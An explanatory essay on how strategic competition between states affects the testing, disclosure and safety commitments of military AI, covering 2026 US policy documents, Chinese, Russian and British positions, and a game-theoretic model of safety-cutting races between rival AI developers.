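# Military AI and the effect of strategic competition on transparency and safety

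## What the argument claims and what would count as evidence

Military AI is any AI system that a state's military institutions develop, operate or use, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). This includes weapons, but also a language model that drafts a staff officer's memo, or software that takes in, sorts and analyses incoming information so that a commander can decide sooner. In targeting, AI helps to pick out whom or what to attack, while people decide how far to rely on it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites reports that Israeli military officers set the threshold beyond which a person counts as a target.

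Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon system, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention, so its operator may not know what it will strike, or when, or where. The Turkish news outlet Anews adds that a human operator may make every targeting decision for a remotely operated drone, and that some autonomous weapons use no AI, distinctions that public debate often misses.

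Governments often justify adopting military AI quickly and secretly by citing strategic competition, a sustained rivalry in which each state judges its security by its power relative to the other. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 is a recent example. Critics reply that this rivalry weakens testing, disclosure and promises of restraint. Their reply combines several claims, and evidence for one need not support the others.

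### Security dilemmas, arms races and modernisation

A security dilemma arises when one state's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe and respond in kind. John Herz named the problem in 1950, and Robert Jervis gave it its best-known formulation in 1978. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre applies it to military AI. He recalls that Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asked in 2016 how the United States should respond if its rivals hand decisions to machines that turn out to decide faster, even if they decide badly. A state that automates to keep up gives its rival a reason to automate further, and both may end up with less control over their own forces than either wanted.

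Such responses are not always mistakes. Scharre cites Charles Glaser, who pointed out that reducing a rival's security can deter an attack, and that arming is sometimes sensible even when the rival will arm in return. Someone who identifies a security dilemma still has to show that restraint would have left the state better off.

"Arms race" is a narrower term, and Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, denies that it fits. He uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more nations at the same time, caused by the rivalry itself. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, whereas growth in an arms race exceeds 10 per cent and may reach 20 or 25. A state that buys new technology at the ordinary pace is modernising, even if it has a particular competitor in mind.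 Scharre cites an estimate that the United States spent $5 billion on defence AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. He held the same view in a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, where he put AI at roughly 1 per cent of the budget and spoke of an "adoption competition".

One reply is that two states could race by improving their software while their budgets stayed flat. This follows from the definition in Huntington's *Arms Races* (1958), which describes an arms race as a progressive, competitive peacetime increase in the quality or quantity of armaments, resulting from conflicting purposes or mutual fears. Scharre's use of Wallace also has a gap, because Wallace's test concerns growth and the 0.7 per cent is a share of one year's budget. The small share does show that AI could not have been driving total spending, since the whole budget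 would have risen by less than 1 per cent even if AI spending had doubled in a year.

The other reply is that funding has changed. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for $1.5 trillion, 42 per cent more than its current budget, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The request included $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which oversees drones and other unmanned systems. That is roughly 240 times the $225.9 million the group received for the current year.

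The figure is a request, and Breaking Defense (2026) notes that most of the money would come through reconciliation, a special budget bill that Congress would have to pass. Task & Purpose quotes a Pentagon official who says that the request consolidates all unmanned efforts, so some of the jump may be relabelling. Spending on drones is also not the same as spending on AI. Even at face value, the group accounts for only about an eighth of the overall increase. Wallace's definition of an arms race also requires a second state whose spending grows for the same reason. The request therefore makes Scharre's spending figure out of date but does not establish an arms race.

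The critics' argument does not depend on calling the competition an arms race. Scharre himself warns that the perception of a race could lead armed forces to cut corners on testing, whether or not military budgets fit the term. The label still matters because it can suggest a single race. *The Geopolitics of AI-Driven Arms Races* (2025) argues that military AI involves overlapping competitions in fields such as nuclear deterrence, cyber warfare and air warfare, rather than one arms race. If that is right, the pressure to cut corners may differ a good deal between fields, and a result about drones may not apply to nuclear command.

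### The safety, transparency and commitment claims

The *safety claim* is that competition reduces safety practice, meaning the testing, review, training and incident investigation by which an organisation tries to prevent failure or unlawful harm. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make a recent version of the claim in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which warns of a "race to the bottom on safety practices". They discuss a race to build AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, so their argument applies to military AI only by analogy. To support the claim, evidence would have to show that an organisation tests less than it would have without the rival. Raw totals can mislead, because an armed force that doubles its test staff while fielding ten times as many systems does more testing overall but less per system.

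The *transparency claim* is that competition reduces disclosure of capabilities, rules, incidents or compliance. An armed force that tested carefully but published nothing would support this claim and count against the safety claim.

The *commitment claim* is that competition causes safety commitments to break. A safety commitment is a stated promise, binding or not, to limit a use, meet a standard or stop under given conditions. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) makes an extreme version of the claim, arguing that competitive dynamics override governance intentions once actors believe their existence is at stake, and that the cause is the structure of the situation rather than anyone's bad faith. It is a preliminary working paper, written with AI assistance, and is more useful as a statement of the position than as evidence for it. Breakage can be hard to identify, because a government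 or company can avoid violating a promise by rewriting it before the condition arises or by wording it so loosely that no conduct could breach it. An unbroken promise is also weak evidence that commitments hold under competition if nobody has yet had a reason to break it.

### Transparency towards whom

A state can become more transparent to one of four audiences (the public, the legislature, allies and rivals) while becoming less transparent to another. If a defence ministry moves its test results from a published report to a classified annex, the legislature can still see them but the public cannot. If it also gives those results to an ally so that their forces can operate together, its transparency to allies rises as its transparency to the public falls. Confidence-building measures, such as notifications and hotlines, are aimed at rivals. Fujimoto and Benz describe them as ways to reduce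 risk through transparency and cooperation rather than through agreed limits on weapons.

Information passes between these channels, mostly from the public to rivals, because rivals also learn whatever a government tells its public. Rivalry therefore gives a government a reason to withhold information from citizens even when it does not object to their having it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) discusses the same problem between states as the transparency-security trade-off, an idea it takes from the scholars Coe and Vaynman. Evidence that proves a state's compliance may also expose that state to attack.

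Rivalry can also increase disclosure. A weapon deters only an adversary who knows of it, so a government may advertise what a system can do without saying how often it fails. Scharre proposes nearly the reverse, that states volunteer information about how they test AI but withhold technical details. Saying that a country has become "more transparent" is therefore nearly useless without specifying what it disclosed and to whom. Even for the use of force, the most public matter, Anews notes that available information does not always establish how far humans were involved in a particular attack.

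### The causal chain and the opposing hypothesis

The critics' argument has four steps. First, decision-makers perceive a rival as close behind or ahead. Second, they place a higher value on fielding a system early. Third, they shorten or skip testing, review and disclosure because these take time. Fourth, more defects survive into service, and more failures follow. The first step is a belief, which need not be correct. CNAS (2019) located the danger in a perception of a race that prompts everyone to rush unsafe systems into use.

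Any step in the argument can fail. A government worried about a rival may give its testers more money as well as less time. Contracting may be causing the delay, in which case officials can move faster without cutting tests. If they do cut tests, some of those may have been redundant. Less disclosure would lead to failures less directly than less testing would, because the effect depends on whether outsiders would otherwise have caught a fault or learned from someone else's accident.

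A slow bureaucracy does not refute the chain either. Scharre's example is the F-35 fighter, which went into production before its first test flight, although the programme took 25 years to reach its first operational deployment. The relevant evidence is therefore a skipped stage, which can occur even in a late programme. Scharre also doubts that officials always deliberately trade safety for speed. Nobody knows the accident rate of a new technology, and institutional pressure can distort how an organisation perceives the risk. Others have given this kind of distortion as an explanation for the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

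The opposing hypothesis is that competition supports safety because it rewards weapons that work. A state that fields unreliable weapons to be first may lose, and commanders want systems they can trust and forces they can control. Scharre concedes that military specifications often make equipment more robust than its commercial counterpart, even if that makes it larger, heavier or harder to use.

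Which effect is stronger probably depends on whom a failure harms and how soon. A drone that misses its target hurts the side that launched it, so that side has a strong reason to fix the fault. A system that wrongly marks civilians as combatants, or that escalates a crisis by accident, may still perform well on the measures its owner tracks. Scharre observes that armed forces in peacetime lack the direct evidence of performance that companies get from a market. The reward for reliability may therefore come only in war, when the pressure to hurry is also greatest.

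### Other causes of erosion

If an armed force has cut its testing, rivalry is only one of several possible explanations. Domestic politics could also be the cause. Huntington noted that a state may expand its armaments to help industry or reduce unemployment, and the growth of the US Navy in the 1880s and 1890s seemed to him unrelated to the actions of any other power. Similarly, an administration hostile to regulation might cut safety offices regardless of what its rivals were doing.

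Wartime need can produce the same cuts as strategic competition. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that time pressure and scarcity in smaller wars may favour hasty deployment, but only if speed and capability matter more to the actors than reliability and predictability. An army under fire is responding to its immediate enemy, which may not be a long-term strategic competitor.

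Budget pressure can also lead a programme to cut safety testing, though less visibly. The V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft with tilting rotors, crashed four times during development and killed 30 service members. Under what government auditors called "schedule pressures", the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Scharre quotes the programme manager blaming a funding deadline. During a period of international tension, an observer who knew only that tests had been skipped could easily have attributed this to rivalry.

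Commercial interest is another possible motive. Chatham House (2026) describes AI companies as increasingly embedded in national security and defence, and a supplier has its own financial reasons to want a sale completed quickly. Companies also have reasons to talk about rivalry. Lawfare quotes a technology lobbyist who argued against separate AI laws in each American state by saying that the country is "in a race with China". The industry would presumably prefer fewer rules even without a rivalry with China. Official and corporate appeals to competition are therefore weak evidence that competition caused a decision. The motives may also be hard to separate. The research group PEASEC, summarising a 2025 article by Schmid, Lambach, Diehl and Reuter, describes a mixture of security, economic and status motives in the politics of AI.

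The timing of a decline in safety practice, and how it varies between programmes, can help show whether rivalry is the cause. If it is, the decline should come after the perceived threat has grown and be greatest in programmes where a rival is thought to be close. A uniform decline across the ministry, including in programmes of no interest to any competitor, would point to budgets or politics.

### What each kind of evidence can show

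A formal model can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, for instance that two states that both fear accidents would still take risks, but not that real governments meet those assumptions. Experiments come closer to isolating a cause, because researchers can vary the competitive pressure and hold the rest fixed, though the volunteers or language models who take part may behave quite unlike a defence ministry. Historical cases involve real states with real stakes. However, there are few of them, many causes acted at once, and the archives are incomplete. Armed forces' records, such as test budgets, staffing and waivers, can show what changed and when, but seldom why. A withdrawn promise by a company is fairly easy to spot because companies publish dated policies, but a commercial motive is nearly always present alongside the strategic one. Negotiations show what governments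 will accept in public, not whether they would comply, and a government may refuse because it distrusts a rival or because it sincerely believes existing law is enough. If competition suppresses disclosure, as the transparency claim holds, incident counts are harder to use as a test of the safety claim, because a fall in reported failures could mean safer weapons or fewer reports.

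## Official reasons for secrecy and speed

Governments publish strategies partly to explain a policy and partly to carry it out. A minister who writes that the country is in a race may well believe it, but the statement is also a way to ask the legislature for money, show suppliers what the government will buy, warn a rival and give officials an excuse to ignore slow procedures. An official text is therefore good evidence of what a government has ordered and the reasons it is willing to give, but weaker evidence of its motives. If part of the text is classified, the public cannot be sure it has seen the main reason.

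In May 2026 President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI hours before the ceremony. The Telegraph India quotes him telling reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that he issued an executive order on AI security on 2 June. The text or the politics may have changed in between. The reason he gave in May would have looked like a complete explanation at the time, but it does not establish which of the two changed.

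### The US strategy of January 2026

The fullest public case for speed is a six-page memorandum that Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, signed on 9 January 2026. In it, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, set out to become an "AI-first" force. Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future "and therefore speed wins". He also referred to "the AI arms race", the label that Scharre rejects, but named no rival and gave no figures for what rivals were spending or building.

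Hegseth then told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment. In AI research, the word usually means that a system pursues the goals its designers or users intend. If he meant this, he judged delay to be more dangerous than a system that pursues other goals. But alignment can also mean agreement between departments, which would fit a passage about cycle times and adoption rates. The Cipher Brief's paraphrase, which compares moving too slowly with "moving imperfectly", is vaguer than either meaning. Hegseth did not estimate the two risks or distinguish between kinds of system, although a faulty travel-booking assistant and a faulty target-selection tool have very different consequences.

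The orders that follow require the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with suppliers to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and buyers must treat this as a "primary procurement criterion". (The department has since renamed this office the Super Intelligence Office without changing its programmes, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.) The office must also measure how fast seven "Pace-Setting Projects" deploy their products, and report the results every month to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research and engineering. One project develops drone swarms, another builds AI agents for battle management, and a third gives chatbots to three million staff.

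Hegseth also ordered measures of usage and mission impact, and made them the main basis for future funding. None of the measures in the public text counts errors or incidents. "Mission impact" could in principle include harmful failures, but project leaders who want to keep their budgets have a clearer reason to deploy quickly and widely than to report faults.

A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly may waive any requirement not set by statute. Read literally, this power covers the department's own directives, including the one on autonomous weapons. Hegseth asked staff to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war", and he listed test and evaluation among the possible "blockers", along with contracting, hiring and data sharing.

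Officials also had to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July 2026, so that a supplier's usage policy could not rule out a lawful military application. Hegseth sent a classified annex separately. Readers of the public text can learn only that the annex contains special initiatives, which the department must accelerate too.

These orders have spread beyond the Pentagon's central offices. Space Force's *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance* reports that the Department of the Air Force tied its own data and AI strategies to Hegseth's "Speed Wins" priority. Other officials could now cite Hegseth's stated reason as an instruction, whatever his motives were.

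### The rules now in force

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. It replaced National Security Memorandum 25, President Biden's 2024 policy, and the associated guidance, which had required agencies to inventory their high-impact national security uses of AI every year. In the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House complained that Biden's policy had burdened adoption with "ideological mandates".

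Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, orders faster adoption of AI, but it also requires national security agencies to test their AI systems and ensure that they are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour to pursue a given set of objectives, which is close to what AI researchers call alignment. NSPM-11 therefore requires, at least on paper, a property that Hegseth had been willing to risk doing without in January.

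Commentators disagree about whether the memorandum favours speed or caution. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first, while Klare sees a more cautious stance. They differ partly because Small Wars Journal compares the memorandum with Biden's policy, whereas Klare compares it, and the executive order of 2 June, with the relative freedom Trump had earlier given technology firms. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American civil-liberties group, doubts that the assurances mean much. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law.

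The main rule on weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the department last reissued in January 2023. It requires autonomous weapon systems to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review certain systems before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary may waive that review for urgent military need. Trump gave the department 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive, and ordered annual reviews after that. The same deadline applied to a new governance policy for AI in national security systems and to another classified annex.

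The pressure to revise the directive came partly from the pace of deployment. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes a speaker in the Senate who said that the department was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". That pace could equally justify a stricter or a looser directive.

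### Testing the arguments for speed

Officials most often argue that the rival will not stop. According to The Cipher Brief, the US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment of March 2026 called China the most capable competitor in AI and said Beijing aims to displace the United States as global leader by 2030. Trump's memorandum adds that competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties, but cites no evidence.

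The intelligence assessment supports the claim that China is competing hard now, but it cannot show how China would respond if the United States offered to slow down on condition that China did too. Even if China would never stop competing, that would not justify every form of haste. For example, it might justify buying a capability but not a 30-day deadline for installing each new model.

The second argument is that restraint amounts to "unilateral disarmament". Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, used the phrase on 23 September 2026, hours before Xi Jinping was due to arrive in the United States. MeriTalk reports that Stanley was rejecting calls for a slowdown, which had grown since Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argued on 12 September for slowing the improvement of AI models. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development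 on the day Stanley spoke.

Stanley's phrase fits a pause that binds only American companies, but not the agreement between Trump and Xi that Sanders has also called for, which would bind both sides. "Disarmament" is also a strong word for improving a technology more slowly while keeping everything already in service. In the same remarks, Stanley said the US technology sector was ahead and would stay ahead, which makes a modest delay sound less dangerous than his metaphor implies.

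The phrase "unilateral disarmament" has more force when officials propose giving up a tool already in use. The National Security Agency has been testing Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds weaknesses in software, on American military networks. Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, summarising reporting by the New York Times, quotes a recently departed official who likened stopping its use to "unilateral disarmament". NSA officials argued that they would find it much harder to repair vulnerabilities in military systems without the model. They risked losing it because of the Pentagon's own dispute with a supplier, not because of a treaty or a regulator.

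A better argument for early adoption is that armed forces learn by using a technology. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), submitted to Congress in May, Stanley described seven years of work that began with Project Maven in 2017. Its engineers built models to find objects of interest in drone video. The models worked, but analysts still had to move between eight disconnected screens, so the engineers worked alongside them and redesigned the tools around how the analysts made decisions. A force that waited for a finished product would have discovered that problem later.

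The Maven story supports early trials with real users. It gives much less support to constantly replacing the model, because the model was not the bottleneck. The Cipher Brief cites estimates that open Chinese models trail the best American ones by three to seven months, and argues that such a lead means little militarily because armed forces take years to absorb AI. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official it interviewed, warned that a three-month lead could vanish if the other side used AI more effectively to speed up its operations. His point is about skill in adopting AI, and changing models frequently might even disrupt adoption, since operators would have to learn each new model's failings.

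Stanley also cites adoption figures. In May he told Congress that GenAI.mil, the department's chatbot platform, had over 1.2 million users. In September he put weekly use at up to 2 million people, compared with perhaps 80,000 who had used AI across the department before. These figures measure access and demand. He gave no comparable numbers for fewer mistakes or better decisions, which would be evidence of learning.

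The last argument is that faster decisions win battles. Stanley's evidence comes from Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began in 2026. He told Congress that Maven Smart System, a targeting and command platform, and a related data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also said that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. The two claims presumably concern different stages of the process, but he did not define either. Nor did he say how many targets were wrongly identified, how many civilians died or what the strikes achieved.

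Speed can help because a missile launcher may move before a slow headquarters approves a strike, and a defender may have only seconds to stop an incoming drone. The Telegraph India reports a Georgetown University case study in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used AI to target artillery as efficiently as the best unit in recent American history, with 2,000 fewer people. But the benefit depends on the quality of the decisions, and a count of targets would not show whether machines were making faster but worse ones.

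American officials and auditors have also raised doubts about quality. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, said in May that people needed confidence that AI would "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". A 2026 audit, reported by MeriTalk, found that the Pentagon had only "limited assurance" that data entering Advana, its main analytics platform, from non-financial systems was accurate and complete. The auditors warned that bad data could mislead leaders. Hegseth has ordered staff to build the new War Data Platform, for combat and intelligence, from Advana. The audit weakens the assumption that a faster system will produce the same judgments sooner, though it does not show that any strike in Iran relied on bad data.

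In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano (2026) accept that competition puts pressure on US forces to adopt AI. Writing in a personal capacity from the National Defense University, they warn that the same pressure can make an institution less tolerant of deep evaluation and debate, and that AI systems filter the options a commander sees. A commander could therefore choose quickly and well from a poor list. They argue this from incentives and do not measure how often it happens.

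### Testing the arguments for secrecy

Hegseth argued for speed at length but gave no reason for classifying his annex. Trump's memorandum explains its annex only by referring to "sensitive national security issues". The closest thing to a public argument for secrecy is a general warning about espionage. Shinego reports in *US Defense Officials Outline AI's Strategic Role In National Security* that Wallace Coggins of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency said in 2025 that adversaries were aggressively seeking to undermine the defence industrial base. The detailed case for secrecy therefore has to be reconstructed from the ways disclosure could help a rival.

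The most obvious reason for secrecy is to prevent countermeasures. An enemy who knows which images a target-recognition model learned from, or which conditions confuse it, can disguise vehicles or build decoys to fool it. Software makes this problem worse because every copy of a model may share the same fault, so one disclosure could expose a whole fleet. This is a strong reason to hide training data, model parameters and unrepaired faults, but a weak reason to hide that a system exists, which office tested it or how many test stages officials waived. The case for hiding a fault weakens once engineers repair it, unless knowing the old fault would help an enemy guess the next one.

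A separate reason for secrecy is to protect sources and data. A model that has learned from intercepted messages may reveal what an intelligence agency can intercept, even if its designers remain silent. But secrecy also keeps information from a state's own forces. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, told Congress in May 2026 that his troops had used AI "bots" during the Iran war to convert top secret intelligence to the lower classification of secret within seconds, so that drone operators could see it. Hegseth's strategy addresses the same problem by requiring any office that refuses a data request from the Chief Digital and AI Office to justify the refusal within seven days. The department has decided that it withholds too much information internally, but it offers no similar test for what it withholds from the public.

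A government may also use secrecy to gain a bargaining advantage. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains that states have an incentive to misrepresent their strength because a rival that overestimates them may concede more, while one that underestimates them may fail to prepare. But a wholly secret capability cannot extract concessions or deter a rival. Fearon's larger point was that such private information can cause wars that both sides would prefer to avoid, so secrecy may improve one side's bargaining position and still make agreement less likely.

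Deliberate ambiguity falls between display and concealment. A government may reveal that it has drone swarms but leave a rival unsure how many it could launch or how well they work, in the hope that the rival will be cautious. But the rival could equally assume the worst and build more. Chinese secrecy may have helped to speed up American adoption of AI in this way. Carlos Perez, of the security firm TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief that China operates models it does not release, so the real gap between American and Chinese models might be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. Officials who cannot rule out a smaller gap can cite it as a reason to hurry.

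These arguments justify withholding particular facts from a rival, but none justifies complete secrecy. The first two would usually allow a legislator or auditor with a security clearance to see information that the public cannot.

### What the United States withholds in practice

Most American federal agencies must publish an annual inventory of how they use AI. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, exempts the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and lets every other agency leave out AI in national security systems. The 2025 inventory contains about 3,600 uses, according to FedScoop, none of them from those exempt agencies, so its growth does not measure growth in military use. FedScoop reports that the number of listed uses rose by nearly 70 per cent from the previous year, whereas Government Executive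 (2026) reports a rise of 105 per cent, apparently because they start from different totals for 2024.

The exemption is broader than needed to address the concern about countermeasures. OMB asks other agencies to certify whether they use AI for ordinary tasks such as scheduling meetings, sorting help-desk tickets and booking hotels, but the Pentagon does not have to do even that. Civilian agencies also may not withhold an inventory entry merely to hide inefficiency, a violation of law or something embarrassing. Outsiders cannot apply that standard to the Pentagon because it has no public inventory under these rules.

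The exemption does not cover waivers. OMB lets an agency's chief AI officer waive minimum risk practices for a high-impact use, and the Pentagon, unlike the intelligence agencies, must report such waivers to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. This duty does not extend to national security systems, which the underlying OMB policy does not cover. The Barrier Removal Board's waivers are separate, and Hegseth did not order anyone to publish them.

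The Pentagon's internal records have also been incomplete. *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the department's first inventory of its AI activities left out classified ones, which officials promised to include in later phases. GAO later closed its recommendation on the inventory because the department had produced a roadmap for completing it, so the closure does not show that the inventory is complete. A recommendation to define who is responsible for what in AI work was still open in August 2026, more than four years after the audit, and officials expected to finish that task in April 2027. These gaps may be due more to bureaucracy than to rivalry, but they mean that a request for disclosure can fail because nobody has assembled the information.

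Disclosure about Maven has been selective. Stanley publicly credited Maven Smart System with helping to strike thousands of targets. In June 2026 the department's inspector general announced a review of unfinished recommendations from five earlier reports. DoW Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) lists two of the five as classified, including a February 2026 evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had integrated Maven. That evaluation may contain details an enemy could use, and it may be favourable. The public has the department's account of Maven's success but not the independent evaluation. An adversary watching the hearing learns that the system is fast but not where it fails.

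### China, Russia and the United Kingdom

China's official reasons resemble the American ones, except that China presents itself as the side that is behind. China said in its July 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon" and that its forces still lagged far behind the world's leading militaries. It also warned of technological surprise and accused the United States of provoking competition among major countries. Xi told the Communist Party congress in October 2022 that China would speed up development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities.

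If the United States argues that it must move quickly to keep its lead, and China argues that it must move quickly to catch up, then almost any estimate of the gap between them can justify haste. Each government can also quote the other's documents as proof that its rival will not stop. These documents make the fear on both sides more credible, but they do not show that either government would reject a reciprocal limit.

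China's December 2021 position paper on military AI urged major countries to develop the technology prudently, refrain from seeking absolute military advantage and keep weapons under human control. At UN talks, China had already supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. Chinese military writing has been more enthusiastic about machine speed than this diplomacy suggests. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) describes Chinese military thinkers who expected combat to become too fast for human cognition to follow. It is hard to see how people would keep meaningful control over such a battle.

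This divergence does not prove bad faith, since an officer's journal article does not set doctrine and may predict that machines will outpace people without recommending it. Chinese authors also disagree with one another. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick found that many Chinese defence experts worried about poor data and untrustworthy systems. Outsiders struggle to tell which view guides procurement, because Chinese law treats defence activities as a category of state secret and Beijing has published no known counterpart to Directive 3000.09. The United States receives more detailed criticism partly because it publishes more information.

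In Russia's best-known and least specific statement, Vladimir Putin told students in September 2017 that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world", and added that Russia would share its knowledge if it became the leader. Russia made a more practical case for autonomous weapons in a 2019 working paper for the UN talks, arguing that they could outperform human operators and reduce errors caused by stress, fatigue or emotion. That might be true of a well-tested system in a familiar setting, but it is not true of autonomous systems in general, and an outsider would need test results to check it. Russia's 1993 law on state secrets covers the development, characteristics and combat capabilities of weapons, so the state may classify those results.

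The United Kingdom cites similar threats but publishes more of its rules. Its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) called for rapid adoption in response to adversaries' use of AI, and an accompanying policy set out ethical principles and opposed weapons without "context-appropriate human involvement". In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence published a directive, JSP 936, on how its staff should make AI dependable. British freedom of information law lets the ministry withhold material whose release would harm the armed forces' effectiveness, but officials must first weigh that harm against the public interest in disclosure. The British case suggests that a state can feel threatened and still publish its internal rules, although published rules do not show whether staff follow them.

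Britain has no official definition of an autonomous weapon system. In *Proceed with Caution* (2023), a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt one. The Ministry of Defence declined, saying in part that a definition could soon become outdated. That concern is reasonable for a changing technology, but without a definition outsiders cannot easily tell which British weapons the government's promise of human involvement covers.

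## Formal models of races between rivals

Officials who argue for speed tend to assume that a rival will hurry whatever they do. Game theorists try to work out when that would be true. They give each side a goal and a set of choices, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which neither side would gain by changing its own choice alone. This shows which assumptions lead to a race to cut safety and which lead to restraint. Many of these theorists were modeling companies or research teams working on a technology far more powerful than a targeting tool or a drone, so their results need some adapting before they apply to armed forces.

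### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that many later authors have extended. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the higher score builds the AI first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The loser's precautions do not affect the risk, because only the winner uses its AI.

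Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If the rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of e = 0.4, when a team considers a rival's success 40 per cent as bad as a disaster.

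Suppose that both teams know both capabilities and that the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below s − D. Overtaking is then worth slightly less than s − D to the laggard, because that is the chance that its AI will work. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, the chance that the leader's AI will work multiplied by the value of a rival's success. The laggard therefore overtakes if

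s − D > (1 − e)s, or equivalently s > D/e.

The leader wants as much safety as possible, since it collects the prize only if its AI works. But if it chose a safety level above D/e, the laggard would overtake it. It therefore chooses D/e, or complete safety if D/e is greater than 1, so s = min(1, D/e).

With a lead of D = 0.3, the risk depends heavily on enmity:

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Safety at which the laggard would draw level | Risk of disaster |
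|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0% |

The lead and the technology are the same in every row. At e = 1 the laggard considers the leader's victory as bad as a disaster, so it would lose nothing by causing one, and the leader has to give up most of its safety to stay in front. At e = 0.3 the laggard would rather let a careful leader win than take the risk needed to overtake it.

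The middle row also shows that the race leaves both teams worse off. The leader's payoff is 0.6 and the laggard's is 0.3. If both could commit to complete safety, the same team would win, but the payoffs would rise to 1 and 0.5. Without a binding commitment, the laggard would cut its safety to just under 0.7, because it would then beat a fully safe leader and receive a payoff above 0.5.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. Bova and colleagues analyse the Windfall Clause, a 2020 proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that companies pledge part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes, so that losing the race would matter less. If the winner had to give away half the prize, to causes that both teams valued as highly as their own profits, an enmity of 1 would have the effect of an enmity of 0.5, and the risk in the example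 would fall from 70 to 40 per cent. A military equivalent is hard to see, because a state that shares a military advantage with the rival it fears no longer has the advantage.

### Whether information raises or lowers risk

Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens if the teams know less. They assumed that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill matters much more than skimping on precautions. For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capability, including its own. The risk is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent if each team knows both capabilities.

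More information is harmful here because a team that knows nothing about capabilities has little to gain by cutting safety. The cut would certainly make its AI more dangerous, but would change the winner only if the two teams were close. Once capabilities are public, teams that are close know that a small cut could decide the race. Teams that are far apart have less reason to cut safety, but in this example teams without this information were already completely safe, so knowing more could not make them safer.

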